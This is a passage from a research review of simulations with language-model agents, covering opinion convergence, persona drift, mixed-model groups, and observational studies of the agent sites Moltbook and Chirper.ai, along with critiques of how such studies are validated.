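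Training can reduce the problem. In the earlier version of the paper, a preliminary attempt by Chuang and colleagues made the length and wording of messages more human but didn't improve the opinions in them. In the current version, they trained three small models on what people wrote in other discussions, which brought convergence closer to the human level for new groups and new topics. The trained twins' opinions still don't change in quite the way people's do. The discussions were between strangers and lasted less than half an hour, so they don't show how much neighbours should converge after a year.

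### Drift without conversation

Agents can also become more alike without communicating with each other. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* describes groups of ten agents, each with a one-sentence persona and a starting opinion on subsidies for electric cars. In each of twenty rounds, every agent wrote a statement, read the other agents' statements and answered six questions. In a control condition, the agents answered the same questions twenty times and saw only their own earlier answers.

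The standard deviation of opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, started at 0.47. The table shows where it ended.

| Model | Alone | In discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Opus 5's agents lost most of their disagreement whether they discussed their opinions or answered alone. Someone who had run only the discussions would have wrongly attributed the change to conversation. GPT-4.1's agents moved apart when they answered alone, so discussion had a larger effect on them than the fall from 0.47 to 0.34 suggests. Sonnet 5's agents had more varied opinions after discussion than after answering alone.

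The researchers then wrote personas that were firmly committed to one side. When questioned repeatedly on its own, every agent stayed on its side in all five models they tested. In group discussion, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash remained in two separate camps, but the spread of opinions fell from 0.58 to 0.39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.41 to 0.18 for Opus 5. Only 60% of Opus 5's agents were still on their original side at the end.

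When the agents started out neutral, no group split into camps, though discussion could preserve or widen a division that the researchers had built in. The study had no human groups for comparison, so the fact that GPT-4.1's agents were harder to persuade than Opus 5's doesn't mean they were more realistic.

### Agreement between opponents

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, studied pairs of agents. They first asked each agent separately to rate its preference on a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, from 1 to 5, and to say how open it was to persuasion. The two agents then discussed the topic, and another model scored their final agreement from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

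With Gemma 3 12B, agreement averaged 3.76 for pairs with identical preferences and 1.90 for pairs with opposite preferences, so opponents mostly went on disagreeing, as expected. But telling both agents to take a strong stance raised agreement between opponents by 0.20, and the pairs of opponents least open to persuasion agreed the most.

Two agents that both strongly liked something scored about 4.8, while two that both strongly disliked it scored about 2.6. If this gap reflects how the agents behave, it would be a serious problem for simulating a boycott or a protest, where people unite over what they oppose. But the low score may be partly due to the judge, which could have mistaken a shared complaint for an argument.

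Mooney and colleagues based their expectations on theories of persuasion and group discussion, not on data from people doing the same task. Two people with firmly opposed views who have just met might also be polite to each other. The nine models were small, with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. Most passed the simple tests, such as whether similar agents agree more, but at most one passed each of the harder tests.

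A general tendency to say "yes" can give a minority far too much influence. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after its owner replaces every part. One agent argued its view, the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument, and the program moved its opinion one step on a seven-point scale. In one set of runs, 90 agents started at "strongly disagree" and 10 at "strongly agree".

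The outcome depended on who talked to whom. When the network mostly linked agents with opposing views, agents running on Llama 3.2 3B moved toward the minority's view, and "agree" became the most common opinion. The network explains some of this shift, because most of the 90 heard mainly from the 10. But the 10 also heard mainly from the 90, so agents equally open to both sides would be expected to meet somewhere in the middle. With more links between like-minded agents, the population stayed mostly on the negative side.

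Gemma 3 4B's agents, by contrast, hardly changed their opinions in any network until the researchers told them how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. The minority view could then spread widely, but if 10% of agents held it at the start, it did so only at the highest level of contact between the two sides.

Cau and colleagues used only one question in this study, worded to say that the ship *is* the same. Llama may tend to give that answer to the puzzle, or it may tend to agree with statements. In an earlier study, they reversed the wording and found that the effect depended heavily on the model. The present study, too, has no human comparison, and its agents had opinions but no life histories that might have given them a reason to keep those opinions.

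### Falling out of character

An agent can lose its persona even when nobody is trying to persuade it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Every four turns, the same four models rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. In 200 conversations without correction, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns.

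One proposed explanation is that the original instructions influence the model less as the conversation gets longer. The model may also revert to the agreeable manner that its training rewarded. Leins and colleagues left out students with mild or no symptoms because earlier work had found that such personas hardly drift. A simulated class with a realistic mixture of students could therefore gradually become one in which nobody seems to have ADHD.

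The researchers tried several corrections, each of which affected only the student's next reply. Reminding the agent to stick to its persona slowed the later decline by 22–27%, and repeating the whole persona slowed it by 35–38%, but these effects wore off quickly. When they repeated the persona on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points in the stretches after a repetition and fell by an average of 5.19 in the others, although the second figure includes the steep fall at the start. Correcting the agent only when it showed signs of drift worked no better overall than correcting it on a fixed schedule.

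In the most successful correction, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote specific instructions for the student, such as to show a symptom that had faded. This slowed the decline by 87%. However, the separate model was given the student's ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success, so the correction may have produced a student that displays symptoms on request instead of one that behaves consistently.

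No real students took part, so it isn't clear how steady the score should be. Someone who has already told a friend about losing her homework may move on to another subject, but that alone doesn't easily explain a fall of more than 70% within 28 turns.

### Mixing different models

If agents running on one model become more alike, an obvious remedy is to run them on several models. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven working models into a group chat to plan a project such as a food delivery app. The prompt gave each agent only a neutral name and the names of the others. Two other models then labelled every message for five kinds of behaviour, including small talk, leading, agreeing and technical detail, and these labels formed a behavioural profile of each agent.

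Profiles in the mixed groups had an average cosine similarity of 0.56, compared with 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Similarity in the mixed groups also depended on the prompt. It rose to 0.77 when the agents saw each other's real model names, because all of them became more technical, led less and agreed less. With an empty prompt it reached 0.89, so a mixed group could be as uniform as a group of copies.

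El Kandoussi also ran each of the seven models alone. Only 4.2% of their messages showed any of the five behaviours, compared with 64.3% in groups, and he concludes that interaction produces the differences. The control can't show this, because a lone agent has nobody to lead, agree with or make small talk with. A better test would have every model reply to the same recorded conversation and check whether their replies already differ.

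Evidence from a simulated social network suggests that much of the difference between agents comes from the models they run on. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) gave agents personas based on accounts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They rotated five open models across simulations, so that each persona ran on different models. This let them separate the effect of the persona from that of the model, which few studies do.

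A simple classifier correctly identified which of the five models had written a post or comment 92% of the time, and 90% of the time for personas not in its training data. It identified the persona 33% of the time, well above the 2.3% expected by chance among 43 personas, so the personas did affect the writing. But in 92% of cases, the closest match to a model's writing under one persona was the same model's writing under another.

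The model assigned to an agent also influenced how much attention it got. Agents running on gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their fair share of comments. The same persona got 11.5 comments per post on that model and 8.9 on Magistral Small.

| Models in the network | Variation in comments per post explained by model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
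| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Roytburg and Ippolito attribute this to adding models, but the mix of models changed too. Every four-model network included both the most popular and the least popular model, while only some of the smaller networks did. That difference alone would make the choice of model look more important.

Neither study compared its agents with people, and there is good reason to doubt that mixing models produces human variety. Suppose half the villagers run on a model that favours a later bus and half on one that doesn't. Opinion in the village then divides by model rather than between the harbour and the hotel. If the researcher swaps the models, the fisherman and the hotel worker swap opinions. The overall spread of opinion might match the real village's exactly, but the opinions would still belong to the wrong people, as the waking times did when the program assigned them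 at random.

The added variety may not last either. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that groups of models talking only to each other consistently explored a narrower range of meanings over time, without further training. Strategies commonly expected to preserve diversity sometimes failed and could make the narrowing worse. The paper recommends regularly adding new data and perspectives from outside. In a simulated village, that might mean giving one agent an experience the others haven't had, such as a fisherman's bad day at sea.

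### Networks, group size and communities

Choices that look like technical details can change the result of a simulation. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) ran 595 simulations of a social network with between 64 and 4,096 agents and randomly varied seven such choices, including the model, the shape of the network, and whether agents with similar opinions started close together. The choice of model had the largest effect on how far agents moved toward or away from consensus, but it explained only 9% of the variation, so no single choice made the outcome predictable.

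Agents in a network can do little to change each other's opinions if they all agree already. When the agents ran on Qwen2.5 7B with written personas, they started out unanimous on two of the three questions the researchers had chosen for being divisive, and nearly unanimous on the third. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues then sorted real social media users into 25 clusters and trained a separate adapter on each, much as LifeMem did for individuals. Agents using these adapters disagreed more at the start and changed their answers almost four times as often.

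It isn't clear which part of the training helped. The researchers didn't test a single adapter trained on all the users together, so the improvement may have come from learning how people write online, not from learning how the clusters differ. They also had no human answers to the three questions. Consensus fell during most runs with the trained Qwen agents, but there was no control in which the agents didn't interact, so we can't tell whether conversation caused the fall.

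*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* let some groups of agents choose whose statements to keep reading. GPT-4.1 agents chose those who already agreed with them, and the final spread of opinion was 0.44, compared with 0.34 without the choice. GPT-5.6 Sol agents showed no such preference, and their opinions still converged. Whether this choice produces an echo chamber can therefore depend on the model.

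Group size affects another kind of variety, the differences between communities. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five games. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history and used those probabilities in place of the model.

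Groups nearly always settled on one word, as expected in a game that rewards agreement. GPT-4o's agents had no clear initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them favoured "African", and larger groups did so more reliably. The last column gives the probability that two separate groups choose the same word, which is p² + (1 − p)² if each group chooses "African" with probability p.

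| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" | Chance that two groups choose the same word |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 52% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 60% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Real villages often develop different words for the same thing. In a simulation where large villages all run on one model, every village might end up with the same dialect. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

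Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", yet groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Questioning the agents one at a time wouldn't reveal this. Flint and colleagues used identical agents without personas and suggest testing groups of different models next.

A designer can avoid relying on conversation and build in the differences between communities. In Marigliano and Carley (2025), in *AURORA*, a language model gives each of 25 simulated Taiwanese communities an opinion on a topic, from −2 to 2, and a salience from 0 to 1 that represents how important the topic is to them. The program then draws the opinions of the community's five members from a distribution around the shared opinion, with a standard deviation of

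σ = σ₀ × (1 − salience)

If σ₀ is 1, members of a community with a salience of 0.9 have a standard deviation of 0.1, while a salience of 0.2 gives 0.8. The resulting population has plausible divisions. For example, military groups strongly oppose unification with China, while student and business groups are more moderate or mixed.

Marigliano and Carley present the close agreement within communities on important topics as a sign of realism, but the formula that generates the opinions guarantees it. Real communities are sometimes most divided over the topics they care about most. The program can draw opinions on such topics from a distribution with two peaks, but someone has to decide when to use it. The study didn't compare the opinions with survey data, and its personas never interacted. The formula it proposes for later interaction is meant to make important opinions harder to change, but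 as written it gives other people's influence *more* weight when salience is high.

### What individual context adds

When agents answer alone, interviews and life histories can make them differ from one another more as real people do. In conversation, such context may give a group realistic differences at the start but fail to preserve them. Each twin in *DEBATE* was given its person's latest answer and the reasons for it, so the twin groups began with the same range of opinions as the human groups, but the twins' opinions still converged.

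Hardly any experiments have varied only the amount of individual context in a conversation. The earlier version of *DEBATE* came closest. Chuang and colleagues removed the demographics, the first rating and its explanation from twins running on GPT-4o-mini. When the twins generated the whole conversation, the average gap between their stance and people's rose only from 1.33 to 1.35. When people's real posts guided the conversation, it rose from 1.24 to 1.34. These figures measure how well individual messages matched, so they don't show whether the extra context made groups converge less.

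In the other studies, Leins and colleagues varied how often they repeated the same persona, and Roytburg and Ippolito moved personas of one kind between models. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues replaced written personas with adapters, which also changed the models' training.

A direct test would run the same model once with short personas and once with full interviews, then question both sets of agents alone and after a discussion. It would also need human groups whose members gave those interviews before talking to each other. *DEBATE* recorded group discussions without interviewing the participants, and Park and colleagues interviewed people for two hours each but did not bring them together.

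## Observation of public communities of agents

Researchers who run a simulation usually write all the prompts and often run every agent on one model. On a public site for agents, thousands of people each set up their own, so the agents start with different instructions and often different models. The largest such site is Moltbook, which opened in January 2026 and closely resembles Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, such as m/philosophy and m/trading, while people are only supposed to watch.

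*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook had over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) counted only 183,565 agents that had posted or commented by the end of July, about 7% of the February total. Those agents had written 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments.

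### A natural test with hidden ingredients

An agent's owner writes the files that shape it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) lists the main ones as SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md, which cover the agent's beliefs, personality, posting habits and what it remembers between sessions. Owners can fill these files with detailed personal histories or leave them almost empty. Moltbook therefore comes close to a natural test of individualised context, because its many agents have different histories and have interacted for months.

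Observing a public community isn't a clean test, because outsiders can't see an agent's files or the model behind it. If the fisherman's agent writes unusual posts, the cause could be his stories or his choice of model, or he might be telling it what to post. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found only a minority of Moltbook's agents are genuinely autonomous.

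The agents also share some instructions. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that an agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server (every 30 minutes since early February), which tells it to read the feed and perhaps comment or post. They found 41 saved versions of the site's instruction files, and "general" was the only community named in the code examples. In the site's first 40 days, m/general received 63.4% of all posts. About 64% of those were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens, so this spam made up about 41% of all posts on Moltbook.

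Most of the agents don't portray a particular person, so they can't be judged on how faithfully they reproduce one. In their profiles, 62% describe themselves as related to AI or technology and 18% as helpers or assistants. Comparing them with Reddit users shows how agent communities differ from human ones, but nobody configured these agents to behave like Reddit users.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that profiles carry almost no information about behaviour, partly because an agent's profile and its posts share only 2.3% of their vocabulary. This is the number of different words found in both divided by the number found in either. If a profile contains ten different words and the agent's posts contain 500, including all ten, the overlap is 2%. Short profiles will therefore almost always score low, whether or not agents act in line with them.

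### Telling communities apart

If a society's communities differ from one another, a reader should be able to guess which one a message came from. Goyal and colleagues tested this with five communities that have the same names on Moltbook and Reddit: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and offmychest, where people confess things that trouble them. They collected everything posted there between 27 January and 9 February 2026, which came to 73,899 texts by 5,042 agents and 189,838 texts by 81,083 Reddit users. For each site, they then trained a classifier to identify a text's community from its words.

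The classifier was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit. Guessing among five equally common communities would be right 20% of the time, so Moltbook's communities differ, but less than Reddit's.

Two communities, consciousness and philosophy, account for almost three quarters of the total difference in F1 between Moltbook and Reddit. The F1 score for consciousness was 0.51 on Moltbook and 0.81 on Reddit, and for philosophy it was 0.46 and 0.63. The offmychest community was nearly as recognisable on Moltbook (0.72) as on Reddit (0.73). Li and colleagues found that agents' identity and consciousness were prominent topics across Moltbook in its first days. If agents discuss their own minds everywhere, a community devoted to consciousness will be hard to distinguish from the others.

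Goyal and colleagues suspected that the sameness came from agents who post in several communities and bring their habits to each. Of the Moltbook agents, 33.8% were active in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. When the researchers kept only authors active in one community, accuracy on Moltbook rose from 60.3% to 80.2%, while on Reddit it barely changed (73.5%). They conclude that the sameness comes mainly from shared authorship and that agents' language isn't inherently uniform.

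The 20-point jump may partly reflect another way the restriction made the task easier. When an agent posts in only one community, recognising the agent is enough to identify the community. If the researchers split the texts at random into training and test sets, the same agents appeared in both, and the classifier could have learned an agent's pet phrases instead of the topic. This would help more on Moltbook, where agents wrote 14.8 texts on average, than on Reddit, where users wrote 2.3. Keeping each author's texts in the same set would rule this out, but Goyal and colleagues don't report doing so.

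The restriction also raised the share of agents that wrote only one text from about 42% to about 63%. An agent with one text can't be active in two communities. Many of the agents that seem loyal to one community therefore could not have been active in another.

A submolt can be distinct from other submolts and still differ from its human counterpart. Goyal and colleagues compared how agents on one site and people on the other used the same words, such as "grief" and "family" in offmychest or "risk" and "profit" in trading. The average difference was more than four times as large in offmychest as in trading. Across all five communities, agents used "I" and related words 72% less often in their posts than people did. The agents' confessions contain much less about the author than people's confessions do, though they are easy to tell from the agents' trading tips.

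### Recognisable agents in a tight cluster

Members of a population can be distinctive even when its communities are similar. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 50 authors had written a text. It was right 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% of the time on Reddit, compared with 2% for random guessing.

Agents post more than people, which gives a classifier more examples to learn from. The researchers therefore repeated the test with equal numbers of texts from the 50 most active authors on each site.

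| Texts per author | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| 25 | 82.3% | 37.3% |
| 50 | 87.3% | 44.9% |

The gap stays above 40 points, so the larger number of texts can't explain it. Topic doesn't fully explain it either, since a classifier that used only eight style features, such as sentence length and number of questions, was right 48.6% of the time for agents and 14.7% for people.

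Yet when Goyal and colleagues plotted authors by these features, most agents fell into one tight cluster, with a few scattered far outside it. Reddit users were spread more evenly. The outliers partly explain the puzzle, because an agent with a very unusual style is easy to identify. The test also used the most active authors, so it shows little about a typical agent.

Consistency is the other part of the explanation. Suppose one agent's posts average 100 words and another's 110, each with a standard deviation of 2 words. A classifier that puts the dividing line at 105 words will identify the author correctly about 99% of the time. Two people might average 150 and 200 words, each with a standard deviation of 50. Their averages are five times as far apart, but the same method will be right only about 69% of the time. Moltbook agents are more consistent than people. Relative to the average,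 the length of an agent's posts varied 36% less than the length of a person's.

High accuracy in recognising authors is therefore poor evidence of heterogeneity. It can also come from differences between the underlying models, since a classifier could usually identify which model had written a post in Roytburg and Ippolito's controlled mixtures.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel et al., 2026) measured how much the writing of 30,076 regularly active agents differed in meaning over nearly five months. It compared each post or comment with the most similar texts that other agents had written in the same week. The average distance was 0.32 for agents and 0.50 for Reddit users, on a scale where two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. In 98% of cases, an agent's weekly average was below the human median. So an agent may be easy to recognise by its style even though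 other agents make nearly the same points.

Individual agents also varied less in what they wrote than people did. The average distance between texts that one author wrote in the same week was 0.49 for agents and 0.79 for Reddit users. For agents, this distance fell by about 0.04 between their first and fourth weeks, a small change compared with the 0.30 gap between agents and people. Agents also became slightly more like their peers on average, but only 45% of them moved in that direction. Most of the sameness on Moltbook was therefore present when the agents arrived, and their first month among other agents added little to it.

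### Six months against early Reddit

Goyal and colleagues compared Moltbook, a new site, with Reddit, whose communities had had years to develop their own habits. Di Ciocco and colleagues instead compared Moltbook from January to July 2026 with Reddit from January to July 2008, just after Reddit first let users create their own communities.

The researchers represented each post title as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where titles with similar meanings lie close together. A community's centroid is the average position of its titles. The researchers measured the distance between two communities as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their centroids. If one community discusses nets and tides and another discusses room bookings, they will be far apart, but if both mostly discuss AI, they will be close.

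The average distance between communities was 0.615 on Moltbook and 0.662 on early Reddit, so Moltbook's communities were about 7% closer together. The difference of 0.047 is modest (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.072). The two sites started at similar levels, and the difference grew as Moltbook's communities moved closer together.

Some of the difference may come from what people posted on Reddit in 2008. Many titles then introduced links to other websites, so they varied with the material they linked to. Agents rarely bring in outside material. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost half of the links on Moltbook led to a single site in the agents' own ecosystem, and fewer than 0.2% led to Wikipedia or the research archive arXiv.

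Moltbook's communities also drifted from the topics in their names. The average distance between a community's name and its centroid was 0.552 on Moltbook and 0.461 on Reddit, and Moltbook's average rose over the six months. Zerhoudi and colleagues give extreme examples from the first 40 days, including a travel community with no posts about travel. When they sorted posts into 13 topics, AI and technology was the most common topic in 80% of the communities they analysed.

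Agents rarely answered each other. Di Ciocco and colleagues looked at groups of three users and found that one pattern, in which a user comments on two others and neither responds, was more common on Moltbook than on Reddit. Patterns in which users responded to each other were more common on Reddit. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and agents returned only 3.3% of the links made by comments.

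### Why the two comparisons disagree

Goyal and colleagues argue that communities sound alike because agents move between them. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that agents concentrate their comments in fewer communities than Reddit users do, so there seems to be little movement to explain the similarity. However, the two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Goyal and colleagues | Di Ciocco and colleagues |
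|---|---|---|
| Time on Moltbook | First two weeks | First six months |
| Communities compared | Five pairs with matching names | 628 submolts and 230 subreddits |
| Reddit baseline | The same two weeks of 2026 | January to July 2008 |
| Text | Posts and comments | Post titles |
| Measure of sameness | How often a classifier names the right community | Distance between centroids |
| Measure of roaming | Share of authors active in two or more of the five | How unevenly each user's comments are spread over all communities |

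Much of that disagreement comes from how roaming is measured. Suppose an agent writes 95 comments in m/general and one in each of five other communities. Goyal and colleagues would count it as a roamer if two of those six communities are among their five. But it would look settled by Di Ciocco and colleagues' measure, because 95% of its comments are in one place. There could be many such agents, since m/general is the default community. Di Ciocco and colleagues left m/general out when they mapped which communities share users, but they don't mention doing so when they measured concentration.

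Looking at only five communities probably exaggerates the difference in roaming too. The five made up a much larger part of early Moltbook than of Reddit, where someone who posts about philosophy may also post in communities about cooking and football but would count as active in only one community. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also checked a sample of 5,042 very active Reddit users and found that 2.4% posted in more than one of the five, so neither the number of authors nor their low activity accounts for the whole gap.

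Moltbook also changed its rules on 8 February, a day before Goyal and colleagues' data end, limiting new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average number of communities a new agent used on its first day fell from 1.42 to 1.04. An active agent uses at least one community, so the average number of extra communities fell by about 90%, from 0.42 to 0.04. The number of actions fell by 88%, so new agents seem to have roamed less mainly because they did less. This supports the idea that roaming was unusually common in the first two weeks, though the figures cover only an agent's first day and the site was changing quickly in other ways.

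The choice of baseline could also affect the result on roaming, since users of a small, young Reddit may have moved around more than today's users do. But the baseline doesn't explain why Di Ciocco and colleagues found sameness where Goyal and colleagues attributed most of it to other factors, since newly opened communities should have been easier for Moltbook to match.

Timing explains that better. Di Ciocco and colleagues found similar distances between communities on the two sites in the opening weeks, which doesn't contradict Goyal and colleagues' results. The number of communities matters too. Five topics as different as trading and confession are likely to remain distinct, while hundreds of submolts can include many that discuss AI under different names.

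The two measures of sameness can also give opposite results. A classifier does well when communities are far apart *relative to the spread within each one*, just as it can recognise consistent agents whose averages are close. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that Moltbook's communities were closer together than Reddit's but also more uniform inside, so they might be easier to classify even though they cover a narrower range of subjects.

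Agents that post in several communities may still contribute to the sameness over six months. People who are active in several communities tend to choose related ones. When Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped communities that shared many users, the average similarity within a group was 0.61 on Reddit, compared with 0.34 when they shuffled the communities at random. On Moltbook it was 0.43, compared with 0.35. An agent that visits only a few communities can still spread the same material to unrelated places if it picks them with little regard to topic. Researchers could test this by recalculating the centroids without agents that post in several communities, which Di Ciocco and colleagues didn't do.

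### Owners who supply unusual material

Neither comparison shows whether individualised context makes a difference, because neither had information about what owners gave their agents. Lai and colleagues asked the owners. They ranked agents by how varied each one's output was and by how much it differed from other agents' output. About 13% of agents were in the top fifth on both measures. They interviewed 11 owners, some with highly ranked agents and some with more typical ones, and surveyed 53 owners of relatively distinctive agents.

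Broad material seemed to make an agent varied without making it distinctive. One owner discussed books, culture and personal matters with his agent at length and said he had given it "a library card". His agent was more varied than 98.8% of the others, but ranked only slightly above the middle for how much it differed from them. The agents that ranked highly on both measures had more unusual sources. One owner had his agent write about the cost of food, based on his experience as a volunteer. Another supplied theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs, and advised other owners to "feed it something that is not about AI".

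This fits the earlier experiments in which real context made survey agents differ more. If a hundred owners give their agents the same famous books, the agents may end up with similar opinions. The fisherman's story about his brother's boat is more likely to make an agent differ, because it is unlikely to be in anyone else's files.

The survey gives only limited support. Among owners of agents with varied output, 69% named originality as one of the main qualities they judged their agent by, compared with 39% of other owners. Among owners who had changed their agent's setup, those with varied agents were more likely to have last changed its model settings, tools or sources of information (39% against 6%) and less likely to have last changed its stored context or memory (18% against 47%). The difference in memory changes could mean that memories make agents repetitive, or that owners edit the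 memory when they notice repetition. With 53 respondents and many possible comparisons, some of these differences may be due to chance.

The interviews have similar problems. Lai and colleagues chose owners according to how novel their agents were and told several of them that their agent had stood out, which may have led those owners to emphasise originality. All 11 owners were men, and most worked in technology. The site also doesn't record whether an owner wrote or edited a post, so some of the most distinctive agents could seem original because of their owners' writing.

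### Who follows whom on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is an older site for agents, modelled on X. Its agents have memories and choose for themselves when to post, search, reply or follow someone. Most start with a written backstory. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024, when models were much weaker than today's.

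The researchers looked for homophily, the tendency to form links with similar others, which is one way human societies divide into groups. Agents were on average 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community as to randomly chosen outsiders. Agents that follow each other might become similar over time, so the researchers also checked how similar they were when the link began, and found that agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent. An earlier study of the site, *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024), also found communities of agents that shared a language or posted similar content.

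The agents may not have preferred similar agents, though. An agent on Chirper.ai finds posts by searching for words or looking at popular topics. If the fisherman's agent searches for "harbour", it will mostly see agents that write about harbours, so it could follow them at random and still end up with similar contacts. Political views influenced who followed whom much less than they do among people. On a scale where 0 means politics makes no difference and 1 means everyone follows only their own side, the agents scored 0.13, and the human network that Hashemi and Macy use for comparison scored 0.58.

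Agents' posts became less similar to their backstories over time, while agents that followed each other grew more alike. Hashemi and Macy regard this as consistent with social influence, but they don't report whether unconnected agents also grew more alike. Without that comparison, they can't rule out that all the agents were drifting toward the same style. The posts also became easier for a commercial detector to identify as machine-written, which fits that explanation.

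Backstories still helped predict agents' views. A model trained to predict from an agent's backstory whether the agent was positive or negative about humans had an F1 score of 0.80, and adding the posts and opinions of the agent's contacts raised the score only to 0.83. For political leaning, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.69. These small improvements don't prove that contacts influenced the agents, because an agent that chose like-minded contacts would be just as predictable from their opinions.

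Agents on Chirper.ai returned 43% of follows, which is similar to people on social media. Following someone takes less effort than holding a conversation, so this isn't directly comparable with the 3.3% for comments on Moltbook. But the difference suggests that how sociable agents seem depends heavily on what a site lets them do and which action a researcher counts.

### What observation can show about causes

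These studies can show how agents on a particular site behaved, and a pattern found among thousands of independently owned agents is unlikely to result from one researcher's prompt. The cause of such a pattern is much harder to find, because owners who write rich backstories may also choose better models, check on their agents more often and join different communities.

Resemblance to human data doesn't show what causes a pattern. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that activity and popularity on Moltbook are distributed much as they are in human communities, with a few agents and posts far ahead of the rest. But agents on the site have few real exchanges, so they can reproduce these overall patterns without interacting as people do.

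Changes to Moltbook's shared instructions offer better evidence because they reach all the agents at about the same time. On 14 February, the site told agents not to post cryptocurrency promotions in m/general. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that such posts fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of m/general fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts there fell too, by about 79%. Something else was reducing activity, and the new instruction may have had only a small effect. Measuring that effect with a before-and-after comparison would require a group that the change didn't reach.

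Evidence on whether owners or other agents have more influence is also mixed. Hashemi and Macy emphasise interaction. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), *The Moltbook Illusion* found that an agent's behaviour depends mainly on its SOUL.md file and hardly responds to social feedback. Lai and colleagues found that other agents' writing was slightly more diverse in weeks when a community had more novel agents than usual. Each additional percentage point of novel agents was associated with a 0.34% increase in diversity, but the confidence interval nearly includes zero. A news event that gave every agent something new to discuss could have produced the same result.

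Trends over several months are also hard to interpret because most agents become inactive. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 93% of the agents with at least five actions had stopped acting before the 40 days were over. Those that remained may have had more attentive owners, so we can't infer from their behaviour what the others would have done.

Random assignment would remove many of these doubts. Lai and colleagues suggest a message encouraging owners to share something from their own lives that their agent hasn't come across before. If Moltbook sent that message to a random half of owners, any later difference between the two groups of agents would be due to the message, even if the models and prompts stayed hidden.

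## Reviews and audits of simulation studies

In 2024, Yuhan Liu and other researchers simulated how fake news spreads among agents who talk to each other. Three groups of reviewers have since examined this study and many others to find out how well researchers check that their simulations resemble people.

### What researchers accept as evidence

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 papers in which several language-model agents represented people and influenced one another. Larooij and Törnberg found the papers by following up the references in earlier surveys and searching a database in March 2025. They left out simulated surveys and teams of agents built to complete tasks. A journal version of the review followed in 2026.

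The review distinguished five kinds of evidence: the opinion of a judge (a person or a language model), resemblance to a well-known social pattern, comparison with another model, statistical comparison with human data, and internal consistency. It generally classed the first two as subjective. In 22 of the 35 papers, the main evidence was entirely subjective, and 15 of those 22 had only subjective evidence.

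Larooij and Törnberg describe this as relying on "believability", but only 14 papers used judges, and their subjective category also covers other kinds of evidence. Liu's team, for example, noted that political fake news spread faster than other fake news among their agents, as earlier research had found. That comparison is weaker than a statistical test, but it isn't an observer's impression of whether an agent seems plausible.

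Their more serious criticism, which also applies to studies that used human data, concerns operational validity, the modellers' term for whether a simulation is accurate in the respects that matter for its purpose. Many simulations of social media are meant to show how a platform's design affects its users, yet the researchers often checked whether the agents' posts were worded like real ones. For a study of whether a new feed causes more quarrels, it matters more whether agents reply to each other when people would.

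### Averages without the spread

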